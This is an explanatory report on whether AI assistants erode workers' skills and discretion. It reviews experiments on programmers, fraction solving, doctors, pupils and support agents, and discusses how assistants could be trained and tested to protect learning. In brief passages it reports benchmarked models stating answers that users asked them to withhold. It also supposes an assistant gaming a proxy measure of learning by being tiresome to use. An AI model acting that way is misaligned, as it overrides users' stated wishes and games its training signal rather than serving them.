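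Over three years, though, doctors could have improved for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. The patients may have differed too. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and 16 in an equal number of matched patients in the rooms with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, published in February 2026, the researchers attribute this difference to patient characteristics they had not measured. They also think the methods of studies on this question have varied too much to support firm conclusions. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a more recent review, likewise calls the findings on deskilling inconsistent.

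On balance, these studies don't establish that AI makes experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy. They are also a fairly mild test of whether AI weakens skill, because a doctor using this kind of AI still steers the instrument and watches the screen throughout, so she gets a good deal of practice. The airline pilots who could no longer navigate unaided had let a computer do the whole task for years.

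### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

The trial with junior programmers that The Next Web described is the best evidence on whether professionals learn less when AI helps them with something new. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Anthropic, where the two did the research, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, so they were new to Trio but not to programming.

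Participants had 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks, including writing a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program run. All could read instructions and search the web, and half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write a complete and correct answer to both tasks. Participants knew that a quiz would follow, but they were also told to work as fast as they could, and they received the same $150 regardless of how well they did. Nobody could use AI for the quiz.

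The group with AI scored about 50% on the quiz and the group without it about 65%. Shen and Tamkin describe the difference as 17%, but their figure of 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15 percentage points. The effect size was 0.74 standard deviations, which is large for such a short session and means that the average person in the AI group did worse than roughly three-quarters of the people without AI. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. Everyone with AI finished the second task in time, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

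Shen and Tamkin think people learned by getting stuck. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. The errors AI users avoided were often instructive, because fixing them required understanding how Trio works. This fits the quiz results, where the gap between the groups was widest on questions about finding faults in code. People who retyped the AI's code scored about the same as those who pasted it, so presumably the thinking mattered and not the time spent typing.

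The researchers also watched recordings of people's screens and identified six ways of using the AI.

| What the person did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the AI to fix or check the code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
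| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The results don't establish that asking AI for explanations protects learning, because participants chose how to use the assistant. The 12 people who asked for explanations averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. But someone who is curious about Trio will ask more questions about it, and would probably also have learned more without any AI. Someone who is lost will paste in one error after another, and being lost could explain both the 31 minutes and the 24%. The comparison is also unfair because it sets the most engaged half of one group against the whole of the other, and the highest score belongs to only two people. To test whether asking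 for explanations helps, researchers would have to decide at random who does it. Anthropic accepts in its own summary that these patterns don't establish what caused the differences.

The main result doesn't have this weakness, because Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned who used the AI. Anthropic also sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to want this finding. The trial is limited more by its length and what it measured. Participants took the quiz right after an hour's work, and nobody knows whether the gap would still exist a month later, when both groups might have forgotten most of the material or learned the rest on the job. Programmers have also moved from chat assistants to agents that write and test whole programs. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from using agents, which leave them less to do.

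Shen and Tamkin's early pilots showed how hard it is to keep participants from using AI. In the first, 35% of the people who were not supposed to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stern warning. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to another recruitment platform and record participants' screens. Other online studies could easily have the same problem without the researchers noticing.

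### Solving fractions after the AI disappears

The programmers' experiment was small, but Liu, Christian and colleagues found a similar effect on much simpler tasks in three experiments with 1,222 people in total (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). In the first two, people in the United States solved fraction problems online. Some had an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the solutions and would give one to anybody who typed "answer?". The researchers removed the assistant without warning after 12 problems in the first experiment and 11 in the second, and everyone then worked on three more problems on their own. They could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

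| | First experiment, AI | First experiment, no AI | Second experiment, AI | Second experiment, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final problems solved | 57% | 74% | 71% | 77% |
| Final problems skipped | 20% | 11% | 10% | 7% |
| Participants excluded from the analysis | 3% | 26% | 12% | 13% |

The first experiment's figures are unreliable because of how it excluded participants. Liu and colleagues wanted to leave out people who couldn't do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who got fewer than three of the first 12 problems right. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still get those problems right by copying the AI. The rule therefore removed many weak participants from the group without AI and hardly any from the group with it, so the group without AI would have done better on the final problems even if the AI had no effect.

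In the second experiment, everyone first solved three easy problems unaided, and Liu and colleagues used the results to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the group without AI a panel of worked solutions, which disappeared when the other group lost its assistant. This was a much fairer test, and the performance gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six, though it was still statistically significant. The difference in how often people skipped problems was not significant, so the title's claim that AI reduces persistence has less support than the claim that it hurts performance. Liu and colleagues report that the overall pattern also held in a third experiment, on reading comprehension.

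The harm was concentrated among people who used the AI to get answers. Liu and colleagues asked the AI group afterwards how they had used it, and 61% said mainly for answers. These people solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. The two kinds of AI user had not differed significantly on the three easy problems at the start, which makes it more likely that how they used the AI caused the later gap.

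But the remaining 12% said they had not used the AI, and they solved 89%. Their experience was much the same as that of the group without AI, which solved 77%, so the AI can't explain their higher score. Confident or determined people were presumably more likely to ignore it. If so, less confident people were probably more likely to ask for answers, and some of their poor results would have happened without the AI. A test of three easy fractions is too crude to rule that out.

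Even the six-point gap may only reflect a difference in practice. The people without AI had just worked through 11 problems by hand and seen the solution to every one they got wrong, and most of the AI group had not. The gap therefore does not show that a few minutes with a chatbot weakened any ability people had before. Less practice is still a problem for an employer if the job is where people get their practice.

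### People who kept some of what they gained

A different experiment, reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), found no harm from using AI. It gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an imaginary email from their boss about a business problem. They studied several sources of information, then wrote a reply diagnosing the problem and proposing a solution. Half could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions without AI about what had caused the problem and what the material had contained.

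With AI, people with little education beyond high school improved by 1.24 standard deviations and more educated people by 0.83, which closed three-quarters of the gap between the two groups. Once they no longer had AI, neither group did worse than people who had never had it. The less educated AI users did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations, but still did worse than the more educated ones.

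Most of the benefit disappeared when the tool was taken away, but a little remained. The people who did best on the later questions had used the AI heavily and worked hard on the task themselves. Heavy users who made little effort had also produced good replies, but they remembered and understood less. The programmers showed the same pattern, and the evidence here has the same weakness, because nobody assigned the participants to work hard.

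The later questions were also about the problem people had just worked on, so someone who had read the AI's diagnosis could remember it and get credit for knowing the cause. Remembering it is useful, but it doesn't show that she could diagnose a different company's problem the next week. Cruces and colleagues acknowledge that these questions are not a general test of whether people acquire skill. Liu and colleagues set new problems, which is a harder test of learning.

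Money may have made a difference too. The Argentine participants could earn a gift card worth about 15 hours' work at the minimum wage, and the questions they answered without AI counted towards it, so they had a good reason to understand what the assistant told them. In the experiments by Shen and Tamkin and by Liu and colleagues, people earned the same whether or not they learned anything.

The most encouraging evidence comes from an actual workplace. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer conversations. As Cruces and colleagues summarise, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The gain was 30% or more for novices and less skilled agents, and small for the most experienced. During occasional outages, agents who had been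 using the assistant kept some of their gains.

The agents seem to have learned better ways of dealing with customers, because they didn't go straight back to their old level during outages, as we would expect if they had only been copying the AI's suggestions. An outage is a good test in some respects, because the agents were doing their ordinary jobs and had no chance to prepare. But an agent can probably remember last week's suggestions for a while, so outages can't show how much she would still know after a year without the AI.

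In a study by Wiles and colleagues that Shen and Tamkin describe, consultants without technical backgrounds used AI to do data science. They could do work that was otherwise beyond them, but only while they had the tool. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an "exoskeleton", a powered frame that helps someone lift heavy objects while they wear it. Wu and colleagues found that AI improved people's everyday writing, such as performance reviews and welcome emails, but people did not go on to write better without it.

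These two results are evidence that people can do new work with AI without learning how to do it themselves. They are sometimes counted as evidence that AI makes people less skilled, but a consultant who could not do data science before the experiment and still can't afterwards has lost no skill. She is no worse off unless her employer wrongly assumes she is a data scientist.

### Why some people learn and others don't

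Whether the worker or the AI did the reasoning explains much of the disagreement between these studies. Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for handing part of a task's mental work to a tool. It doesn't harm learning if the person doesn't need to learn the part handed over. A programmer who asks the AI what a command does, then works out how to use it, has handed over only the search for a fact, while one who asks for the finished code has handed over what the exercise was supposed to teach.

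The call center fits this explanation. The agent reads a suggested reply, decides whether it suits the customer, and quickly finds out whether it worked. She may do this dozens of times a day. In other settings people can skip these steps. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI and jobs* that the large gains inexperienced people make in experiments on simple tasks may come from "passive pasting", or handing in the AI's output unchanged.

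Still, this explanation rests mostly on comparisons between people who chose to use AI in different ways. Assigning people to different kinds of assistant would give more convincing evidence. Researchers have done this with school pupils in mathematics, and found that an assistant that gave hints did less harm than one that gave answers.

A worker's experience also matters. Novices have the most to learn from a good example, which may be why new support agents gained so much from the assistant, but they also miss the most if the AI does the work for them. The outcome seems to depend on whether the novice can follow what the AI is doing. A new support agent can see at once why a suggested apology is better than her own, but a consultant who knows no statistics can read every line of an AI's data analysis and be no closer to writing one. Experienced people already have the skill and would lose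 it slowly if at all. That would explain why the evidence of harm is clearer among people learning Trio than among doctors with decades of practice.

The timing of a test matters as well as its content. Most of these experiments tested people within minutes. A test that soon can reasonably show whether someone took in what they were doing, but it can't detect a skill fading from disuse, which takes longer. It may also exaggerate harm if people are briefly annoyed or disoriented when a tool is removed without warning. The Norwegian study avoided this exaggeration by letting doctors get used to working without AI again before testing them, and it found no loss of skill.

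An employer could roughly predict from this that junior staff will probably learn little if they mostly approve an agent's finished work and nobody asks them to explain it, however good the work is. If they draft something first, or have to defend the result to a colleague who asks hard questions, they may well learn something from the same AI. There is no good reason to expect experienced staff's skills to collapse suddenly, but there is little evidence about what happens after several years.

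### What happens over years

None of these studies randomly assigned workers to do their real jobs with or without AI for years and then tested what each group could do alone. The randomised experiments lasted about an hour or less. The studies of real jobs lasted longer, but the Polish clinics changed in other ways when they got AI, and the Norwegian doctors all went through the three stages in the same order, so their natural improvement over time could have hidden a loss of skill.

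Practical obstacles help explain the gap. To run a long trial, a company would have to keep a useful tool from half its staff for years, and Shen and Tamkin's pilots suggest that many of those workers would use one anyway. The AI would also change during the trial, so the results of a study that began with the chat assistants of 2024 would now describe a way of working that many programmers have abandoned.

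The existing tests also measure only some of the skills these workers need. Fraction problems and quiz questions about Trio have one right answer. The number of growths a doctor finds is a fair measure of how carefully she looks, but not of whether she knows what to do about an unusual one. None of these experiments measured judgment in cases that the rules don't cover, which is probably the ability that takes longest to build. Cruces and colleagues came closest with their business problem, but their participants had only just seen the answer.

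None of these studies measured how quickly people recover. A programmer who scored 50% on the quiz might catch up in an afternoon if she ever needed to use Trio without AI, and then the lower score would hardly matter. But if she had spent the first five years of her career handing every such task to AI, catching up could take far longer, because besides learning the library she would have to learn how to work out why a program fails.

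## How an AI assistant could be trained and tested to protect skill and discretion

A developer who wanted that programmer to keep learning would have to change what training rewards. Developers generally improve a language model in two ways. In one, people compare several answers to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. In the other, the model attempts tasks that software can check, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests, and training reinforces whatever worked. Both methods reward the model as soon as the work is done, long before anyone knows whether the user could do it alone. An assistant gets no extra reward for leaving its users more capable, and it loses reward if its hints lead to more mistakes along the way. Liu and colleagues contrast this with a good mentor, who stops solving a student's problems after noticing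 that the student isn't learning.

Users' approval doesn't correct for this, because people don't reliably prefer designs that make them think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals, find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI recommended a substitution and gave reasons, but for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient. Some people saw its advice immediately, while others had to click for it, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first. Psychologists call these requirements cognitive forcing because they interrupt the habit of accepting advice without thinking.

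| Found the right ingredient | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing helped people catch the AI's mistakes, but when the AI was wrong they still did far worse than people who never saw its advice. People found the forcing designs more complex and, on average, liked them only slightly less, a difference that could be chance. The more someone liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A developer who trained on such ratings would have no reason to add forcing and some reason to remove it.

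### Giving weight to unaided performance

The obvious remedy is to add what the user can do alone to the objective. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the formula

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here r is the reward, p is success on the present task and d is success on a later one without AI. λ is the weight on learning, from 0 (only p counts) to 1 (only d counts). The right value depends on how often the worker has to act alone and how serious the consequences are when she fails.

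Suppose an airline can give its trainee mechanics either of two assistants. The numbers are invented.

| | Success with the assistant | Eventual success alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gives answers | 95% | 50% |
| Gives hints | 85% | 90% |

Let s be the share of tasks that a mechanic has to do alone. Her overall success rate is then

- with answers: 0.95(1 − s) + 0.50s = 0.95 − 0.45s
- with hints: 0.85(1 − s) + 0.90s = 0.85 + 0.05s

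Hints do better if 0.85 + 0.05s > 0.95 − 0.45s, which simplifies to s > 0.20. If she works alone on a fifth of her tasks or fewer, the airline has no reason to choose hints.

This treats every failure as equally bad, but a mechanic may be alone precisely when a mistake is most expensive. Let an ordinary failure cost 1 and a solo failure cost k. The expected cost per task is

- with answers: 0.05(1 − s) + 0.50ks
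- with hints: 0.15(1 − s) + 0.10ks

Hints are better if 0.40ks > 0.10(1 − s), which means k > 0.25(1 − s)/s. If she works alone on 10% of tasks, k must exceed 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. If she works alone on 1% of tasks, k must exceed about 25. An undetected fault in an aircraft could easily be that much worse than a delayed repair, but few mistakes in a sales presentation would be.

The two results are equivalent. The weight on unaided performance is λ = ks/(1 − s + ks), and hints are the better choice whenever λ exceeds 0.20.

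The calculation ignores the learning period, when the mechanic gets hints but hasn't yet gained the skill. Suppose she works alone on 30% of tasks. Hints eventually raise her overall success rate from 81.5% to 86.5%, or five more successes in every hundred tasks. Until her solo work improves, though, hints lead to seven fewer successes in every hundred. If her solo work improved only at the end of 500 tasks, she would need another 700 to make up the loss. Real improvement would be more gradual and the loss smaller, but the airline could still have a net loss if she left early.

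Hints only slow down an experienced mechanic who already succeeds alone 90% of the time and would keep that skill anyway. The formula has no term for discretion, so a mechanic who obeys every recommendation and passes every solo test gets the maximum score. A developer who cares about discretion has to require it separately, for instance by training the assistant to state an objection once and then help with whatever the mechanic has decided.

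### An attempt to train for learning

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether software could learn to raise d. Participants chose which of two sets of exercises better suited an imaginary person, given that person's goals and health. For each question, the software could offer no help, a reason without a recommendation, a recommendation with a reason, or help on request. The researchers first collected data from 142 people who got this help more or less at random. When someone later answered a question about the same concept without AI, the researchers credited the result to the kind of help they had received earlier. An algorithm then selected which help to offer each person, aiming for either immediate accuracy (λ = 0) or learning (λ = 1).

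In an experiment with 316 people, those who enjoy demanding thinking got 75% of questions right with the version optimized for accuracy, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI alone. This result was partly due to an unrealistic advantage, because the software was given advance information about whether its recommendation was wrong and could withhold it.

The version that aimed for learning mostly failed to improve it. On later questions without AI, it beat the accuracy version only among people who are less fond of demanding thinking, and it did no better than giving everyone a recommendation and a reason every time. In a second experiment, with 964 people, it had no significant advantage over the accuracy version for anyone. Buçinca and colleagues attribute this partly to a weak signal and partly to the four kinds of help, none of which reliably teaches.

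Both problems would be worse for a workplace assistant. A programmer might have thousands of conversations with it in a year, and it would be hard to tell which of them helped her debug alone by the end of the year. Training can also reinforce only the kinds of help the assistant is able to give, so someone first has to find help that teaches.

### Which kinds of help teach

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) compared two assistants in mathematics lessons at a Turkish high school. Nearly a thousand pupils practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a GPT-4 tutor, or only their textbook and notes. Teachers had helped to design the tutor, which gave hints rather than answers. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

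| Compared with pupils who had no AI | Scores in practice | Scores in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot felt they had learned as much as their classmates. A satisfaction survey would therefore have missed the harm to their learning.

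The two assistants also differed in accuracy. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that the ordinary chatbot was right only about half the time, whereas the researchers had given the tutor the correct solutions. Some pupils may have done badly in the exam because they learned the chatbot's mistakes. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues' assistant had the correct solution to every fraction problem and its users still did worse afterwards.

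The tutor prevented a loss but didn't produce a gain, so it doesn't support my assumption that hints would bring trainee mechanics a large improvement. Gains do seem possible, since *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports better learning in a randomised experiment with 334 university students. But students preparing for an exam have time set aside for learning, and a tutor that has the right solutions has an advantage over an assistant diagnosing an unfamiliar fault.

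An assistant may also be able to teach while giving its answer, if it explains why that answer differs from the one the worker would probably have reached. Most explanations only justify the AI's choice. Suppose a mechanic would probably suspect the fuel pump, but the fault is in the wiring. A contrastive explanation would tell her why the evidence points to the wiring rather than the pump. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on 628 people. Contrastive explanations improved their independent decisions more than ordinary explanations did, without making their assisted decisions less accurate. If this held at work, the airline could have both finished repairs and skilled mechanics, at least where the assistant can predict what people will get wrong.

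A third approach is to show people how they are using the assistant, without changing its answers. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, had 704 British adults practise fractions and then take a test without AI. The assistant offered guidance by default and gave a full answer only to people who explicitly asked for one. After each problem, some participants got a short message describing how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their own practice and what to watch for next. Others earned points for working independently. A correct answer was worth ten points if they had worked it out themselves or with guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the whole answer.

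| Group | Practice problems with a request for the full answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Maier and colleagues report that feedback cut the odds of asking for a full answer to 0.47 times their level without feedback, and raised the odds of solving a test problem to 1.51 times. The points had no significant effect on either. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

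The evidence for feedback is weak. The researchers tested only for effects in the direction they had predicted, and the two-sided 95% confidence intervals, 0.22 to 1.00 and 0.98 to 2.33, barely include no effect. The test came straight after practice, so nobody knows how long the benefit would last. There was also little harm for feedback to undo, because people with AI alone did not do significantly worse than people without it.

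Still, the feedback seems to have changed the right behavior. After asking for a full answer, people asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time without feedback and 56% with it. The points, by contrast, made people use the assistant less for all purposes. The points were worth no money, so a cash bonus might work differently. But a bonus for avoiding the assistant could also discourage useful questions.

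The assistant's default may have mattered as much as either intervention. Fewer than 40% of the people who had only the AI ever asked it for a full answer. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, where the assistant readily supplied answers, most people said they had used it mainly to get them. The two studies differed in other ways, but requiring users to ask explicitly for a full answer is a small obstacle that a developer could easily add.

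### Rewarding a person's influence over what happens

A developer could reward the assistant for increasing the user's ability to affect what happens, instead of rewarding particular skills. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding it, call this ability empowerment. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2005 definition of empowerment as the mutual information between someone's actions and the future state of their surroundings. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. If a mechanic can choose among four repairs and each reliably has a different result, her empowerment is two bits, because 2² = 4. If the airline's software orders the same repair whatever she chooses, her empowerment is zero.

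This comes closer to measuring discretion than any score for finished work does. It also has the attraction that the developer doesn't need to know what she wants. But an assistant that maximised empowerment could go wrong in several ways:

- It could multiply trivial choices. Eight ways to format a report are worth three bits, while a choice between two ways to fix an engine is worth one.
- It could put off decisions, because every repair the mechanic completes rules out others.
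- It could make her more dependent. An assistant that gives answers greatly expands what a novice can bring about, for as long as it is switched on.
- It could empower her at someone else's expense. A recruiter who may reject people without giving a reason has more influence over hiring, and the applicants have less.

A developer could reduce these problems by counting only outcomes that matter to the job, measuring what the worker can achieve with the assistant turned off, and checking the effect on other people. But someone would then have to specify which outcomes matter and to whom, which empowerment was supposed to avoid.

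### What developers already do about reliance

Developers have said little about skill in their technical documents. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the reports that seven leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, published about their models between 2022 and 2025. The reports regularly discussed hate speech, dangerous content, misuse and factual errors, but paid far less attention to deskilling and addiction. At leading AI conferences in 2025, only ten of about 18,000 papers concerned threats to users' thinking or mental health, and none concerned deskilling. A keyword search can miss discussions that use different terms, and this one doesn't cover anything the companies wrote in 2026. A plausible reason for the neglect is that a reviewer can spot a slur in a single answer, while an answer that contributes to someone's loss of skill looks like any other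 helpful answer.

The same three companies do offer modes for people who want to learn: ChatGPT Study Mode, Gemini Guided Learning and Claude Learning Mode. All three emphasise asking guiding questions and supporting the user's own reasoning. They suit a student who has decided to study, but a junior programmer with a deadline has little reason to switch one on. Maier and colleagues also cite research in which people got round restrictions on giving answers when an unrestricted assistant was available, and withholding answers discouraged weaker learners and made them more dependent.

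### Testing the assistant without its users

A developer can cheaply test how a model treats someone who wants to learn. Sturgeon and colleagues' HumanAgencyBench used one language model to write 500 imaginary requests for each of six behaviors and another to score the replies of 25 models. In the tests of whether a model encourages learning, the imaginary user is usually a student who asks for guidance but not the answer. A model that states the answer anyway loses seven points out of ten, and one that asks no guiding questions loses four.

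The average score was 33.5%. Claude 4.1 Opus did best with 62%, and GPT-5 scored 43%. Typically, a model explained the method at length and then stated the answer. This did not respect the user's wishes, since the user had asked for the opposite. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Another of the six behaviors is closer to discretion. In these tests, an imaginary user has an odd preference, such as a fondness for palindromes, and must choose between satisfying it and making more money. The tests measure whether the model helps with what the user wants or steers them towards the money. The average score was 42%.

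Such tests are useful for comparing versions of a model. The Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% or more on declining to become a user's close companion or personal professional adviser, but the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. A company that had tested only the older models would have badly misjudged the newer ones. Small additions to a request can also change a model's behavior. One model often asked clarifying questions, but did so less after almost any addition, such as a word limit. Employers routinely add instructions of this kind, so they need to test the assistant as they have set it up.

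But these tests don't measure whether a worker learns anything. Each consists of one message and one reply, and a model can get full marks for asking good questions that a tired mechanic would ignore. The scoring is also uncertain. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, agreement between individual human raters and the average of the others was only 0.32, and agreement between the AI judge and the human average was 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the results as a score to maximise, and recommend randomised trials with people.

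### Testing the people who use it

Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, observes that most commercial evaluations measure little more than performance with the AI. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, show how misleading that can be. They had 124 people put six objects in order using five clues, first without AI, then for 20 minutes in which some could use it, then without it again. For a small deduction from their score, those with AI could ask it where one object belonged, and its answer was always correct.

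Wu and colleagues then used each person's performance in the middle stage to predict their performance in the last. The predictions were too high by 0.22 correct objects a minute for people who had asked for help and too low by 0.15 for those who had not. These errors are modest, since people in the last stage placed between three and four objects a minute. But a manager who compared staff by their assisted output would overrate the ones who relied on the AI and underrate the rest.

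Time spent thinking before the first request weakly predicted how much people improved, but the number of requests did not. People chose how long to think, so this may partly reflect how determined they were. In the randomised part of the experiment, people with the cheaper help improved less than those without AI, but the difference was not significant by the usual standard. In the last stage, they were as accurate as the others but slower.

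An employer who wanted to know what an assistant does to its staff could combine five measurements:

- **A test before use.** Workers do typical tasks without AI, and some teams get the assistant several months after the others, so that the employer has a comparison.
- **Later tests without AI.** The same workers repeat the exercise after perhaps three, six and twelve months, following a few days without the assistant so that surprise doesn't distort the result.
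- **New cases.** The tests include problems that workers haven't seen with the AI's help, because they might simply remember its answers.
- **Planted errors.** Workers review a set of AI recommendations, some of which the testers know to be wrong.
- **A record of overruling.** The employer notes how often workers reject the AI's advice, how often they are right, and what it costs them.

Planted errors matter because good advice on ordinary cases can make people worse at unusual ones. Tsipursky describes a study of 758 knowledge workers in which AI improved their results on 18 consulting tasks. The researchers also chose a problem because it was beyond the AI's abilities, and people with AI were 19% less likely to solve it correctly than people without it.

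Testers should put the errors in simulated or completed cases, never in a live repair. Buçinca and colleagues' exercise software gave wrong recommendations on six of 21 questions, and anyone who sees that many errors will soon become suspicious. Rarer errors are more realistic but yield less data. If one case in 50 contains an error, a mechanic who reviews 400 cases will see only eight errors, too few to judge her by. Fifty mechanics would see 400 between them. Testers must also count how often workers reject correct advice, since someone who rejects everything will catch every error.

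The record of overruling is hard to interpret on its own. A mechanic who never overrules the AI may be careless or afraid, or the AI may never have been wrong. Suppose an audit of finished repairs finds that the AI was wrong in 4% of cases, and mechanics overruled it in 1%. Then mechanics accepted at least three-quarters of its errors. To find out why, the employer would need to check whether mechanics have both the authority and the practical freedom to overrule the AI. Asking workers how free they feel isn't enough, as the recruiters who felt in full control showed. The Human Agency Scale isn't enough either, because it measures involvement rather than discretion.

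Few employers could do all this by themselves. Maier and colleagues calculated that they needed about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small effect. An airline may not have that many mechanics doing similar work, but a developer could combine results from several customers. Each customer could then put the measured success rates into the formula, with its own estimates of how often its workers are alone and what their mistakes cost.

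### Gaming, privacy and people who just want the answer

Once a test affects sales or bonuses, people will look for easy ways to do well on it. An employer could raise its average without teaching anyone. If 40 mechanics succeed alone on 80% of tasks and ten succeed on 40%, the average is 72%. If the weaker ten leave, it rises to 80%. Reporting results for everyone who took the first test, including those who left, would prevent this. Workers could also do badly on the first test on purpose. Or they could secretly use AI in the later ones, as many people did in the pilots of the coding-skill trial.

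Because it takes months to learn how well people perform unaided, a developer will be tempted to train the assistant on a quicker measure that usually accompanies learning, such as how long people think before they ask for help. But an assistant could increase that time by being tiresome to use, and a worker who delays asking may be doing something else. An assistant could just as easily ask guiding questions without teaching anyone. A developer can use such measures during training, but should judge the finished assistant by tests of people that were not used in training.

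Privacy is a problem even if nobody cheats. Maier and colleagues' system stored every conversation, answer and time on a server so that it could write its feedback. Participants had agreed to this for a short experiment. In a hangar, the same records would show which faults each mechanic can't find and when she ignored the AI. If managers could use them to decide whom to dismiss, mechanics would have good reason to ask their questions on a private phone and to accept advice they doubted, and the records would no longer show how people really work.

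It would be safer to show feedback only to the worker, delete the underlying conversations soon afterwards, and give managers results for whole groups. An airline still has to know whether a particular mechanic is competent to release an aircraft, but it can test her with a scheduled exam, as airlines do with pilots, without searching her daily conversations.

Some workers won't want to be taught, and pressing them can backfire. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much friction can increase mental load and reduce performance and trust. The same design also affects people differently. In the experiment with meals, cognitive forcing tended to be more helpful for people who enjoy demanding thinking. In the experiment with exercises, people who enjoy such thinking less rarely asked for help, so an assistant that helps only on request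 may leave them without any.

A sensible default for the assistant would depend on the task and the person. A trainee preparing for her federal exams might get guidance first, and the full answer if she asks for it. A mechanic who has written the same maintenance report for 15 years should just get the report. If the airline needs her to trace electrical faults unaided, it can schedule practice during paid hours rather than have the assistant quiz her while an aircraft is waiting.

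## Whether employers and developers would protect skill unprompted

An airline that schedules practice during paid hours gives up some repairs its mechanics could have finished with AI. It may still think the practice worthwhile, because a company that depends on skilled staff loses money when their skills fade. Singh and colleagues report that the oil company Shell requires early-career staff to frame a problem themselves before they use AI. They also cite a Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders already saw deskilling, and more than 60% expected it to become a real threat within three to five years. These are leaders' impressions, not measurements of skill, but managers who have noticed a problem have a reason to fix it.

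That reason is weaker if the worker might take her skill to another employer before it pays off.

### Who pays for training

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that a company in a competitive labor market would not pay for general training, meaning training just as useful to other employers. Once a worker has the skill, rivals will offer her a wage that reflects it, and her employer has to match the offer or lose her. Becker expected general training to happen anyway, with workers paying for it themselves by accepting lower wages while they learned and earning more afterwards.

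Suppose that keeping a mechanic involved in diagnosis, instead of leaving it to AI, costs her airline $3,000 in output now but gives her skill that will later be worth $5,000 to whoever employs her. If she is sure to stay at the same pay, the airline gains $2,000. If there is a 50% chance that she leaves, the airline expects only $2,500 back, so it declines. It would go ahead only if her chance of leaving were below 40%. Since another employer would benefit from her skill if she left, declining forgoes an overall gain of $2,000.

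A lower wage during training can solve this. If she takes $500 less while she learns, the airline breaks even. She should agree if another employer would pay her the full $5,000 for her skill, since a 50% chance of that is worth $2,500 to her. In Becker's version, the airline has to match outside offers, so she collects the $5,000 whether she leaves or stays. She would then have to accept a pay cut of the full $3,000 but would still come out $2,000 ahead.

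There are several situations in which a lower wage can't solve the problem:

- The airline can't cut her pay, because she already earns the minimum wage or because company salary bands fix it.
- She can't live on less, and no bank will lend against a skill it could never repossess.
- She can't tell whether the job will teach her anything. The airline could pay her a trainee's wage and then have her approve the AI's diagnoses all day.
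- Much of the benefit goes to passengers, who pay neither her nor the airline for it.

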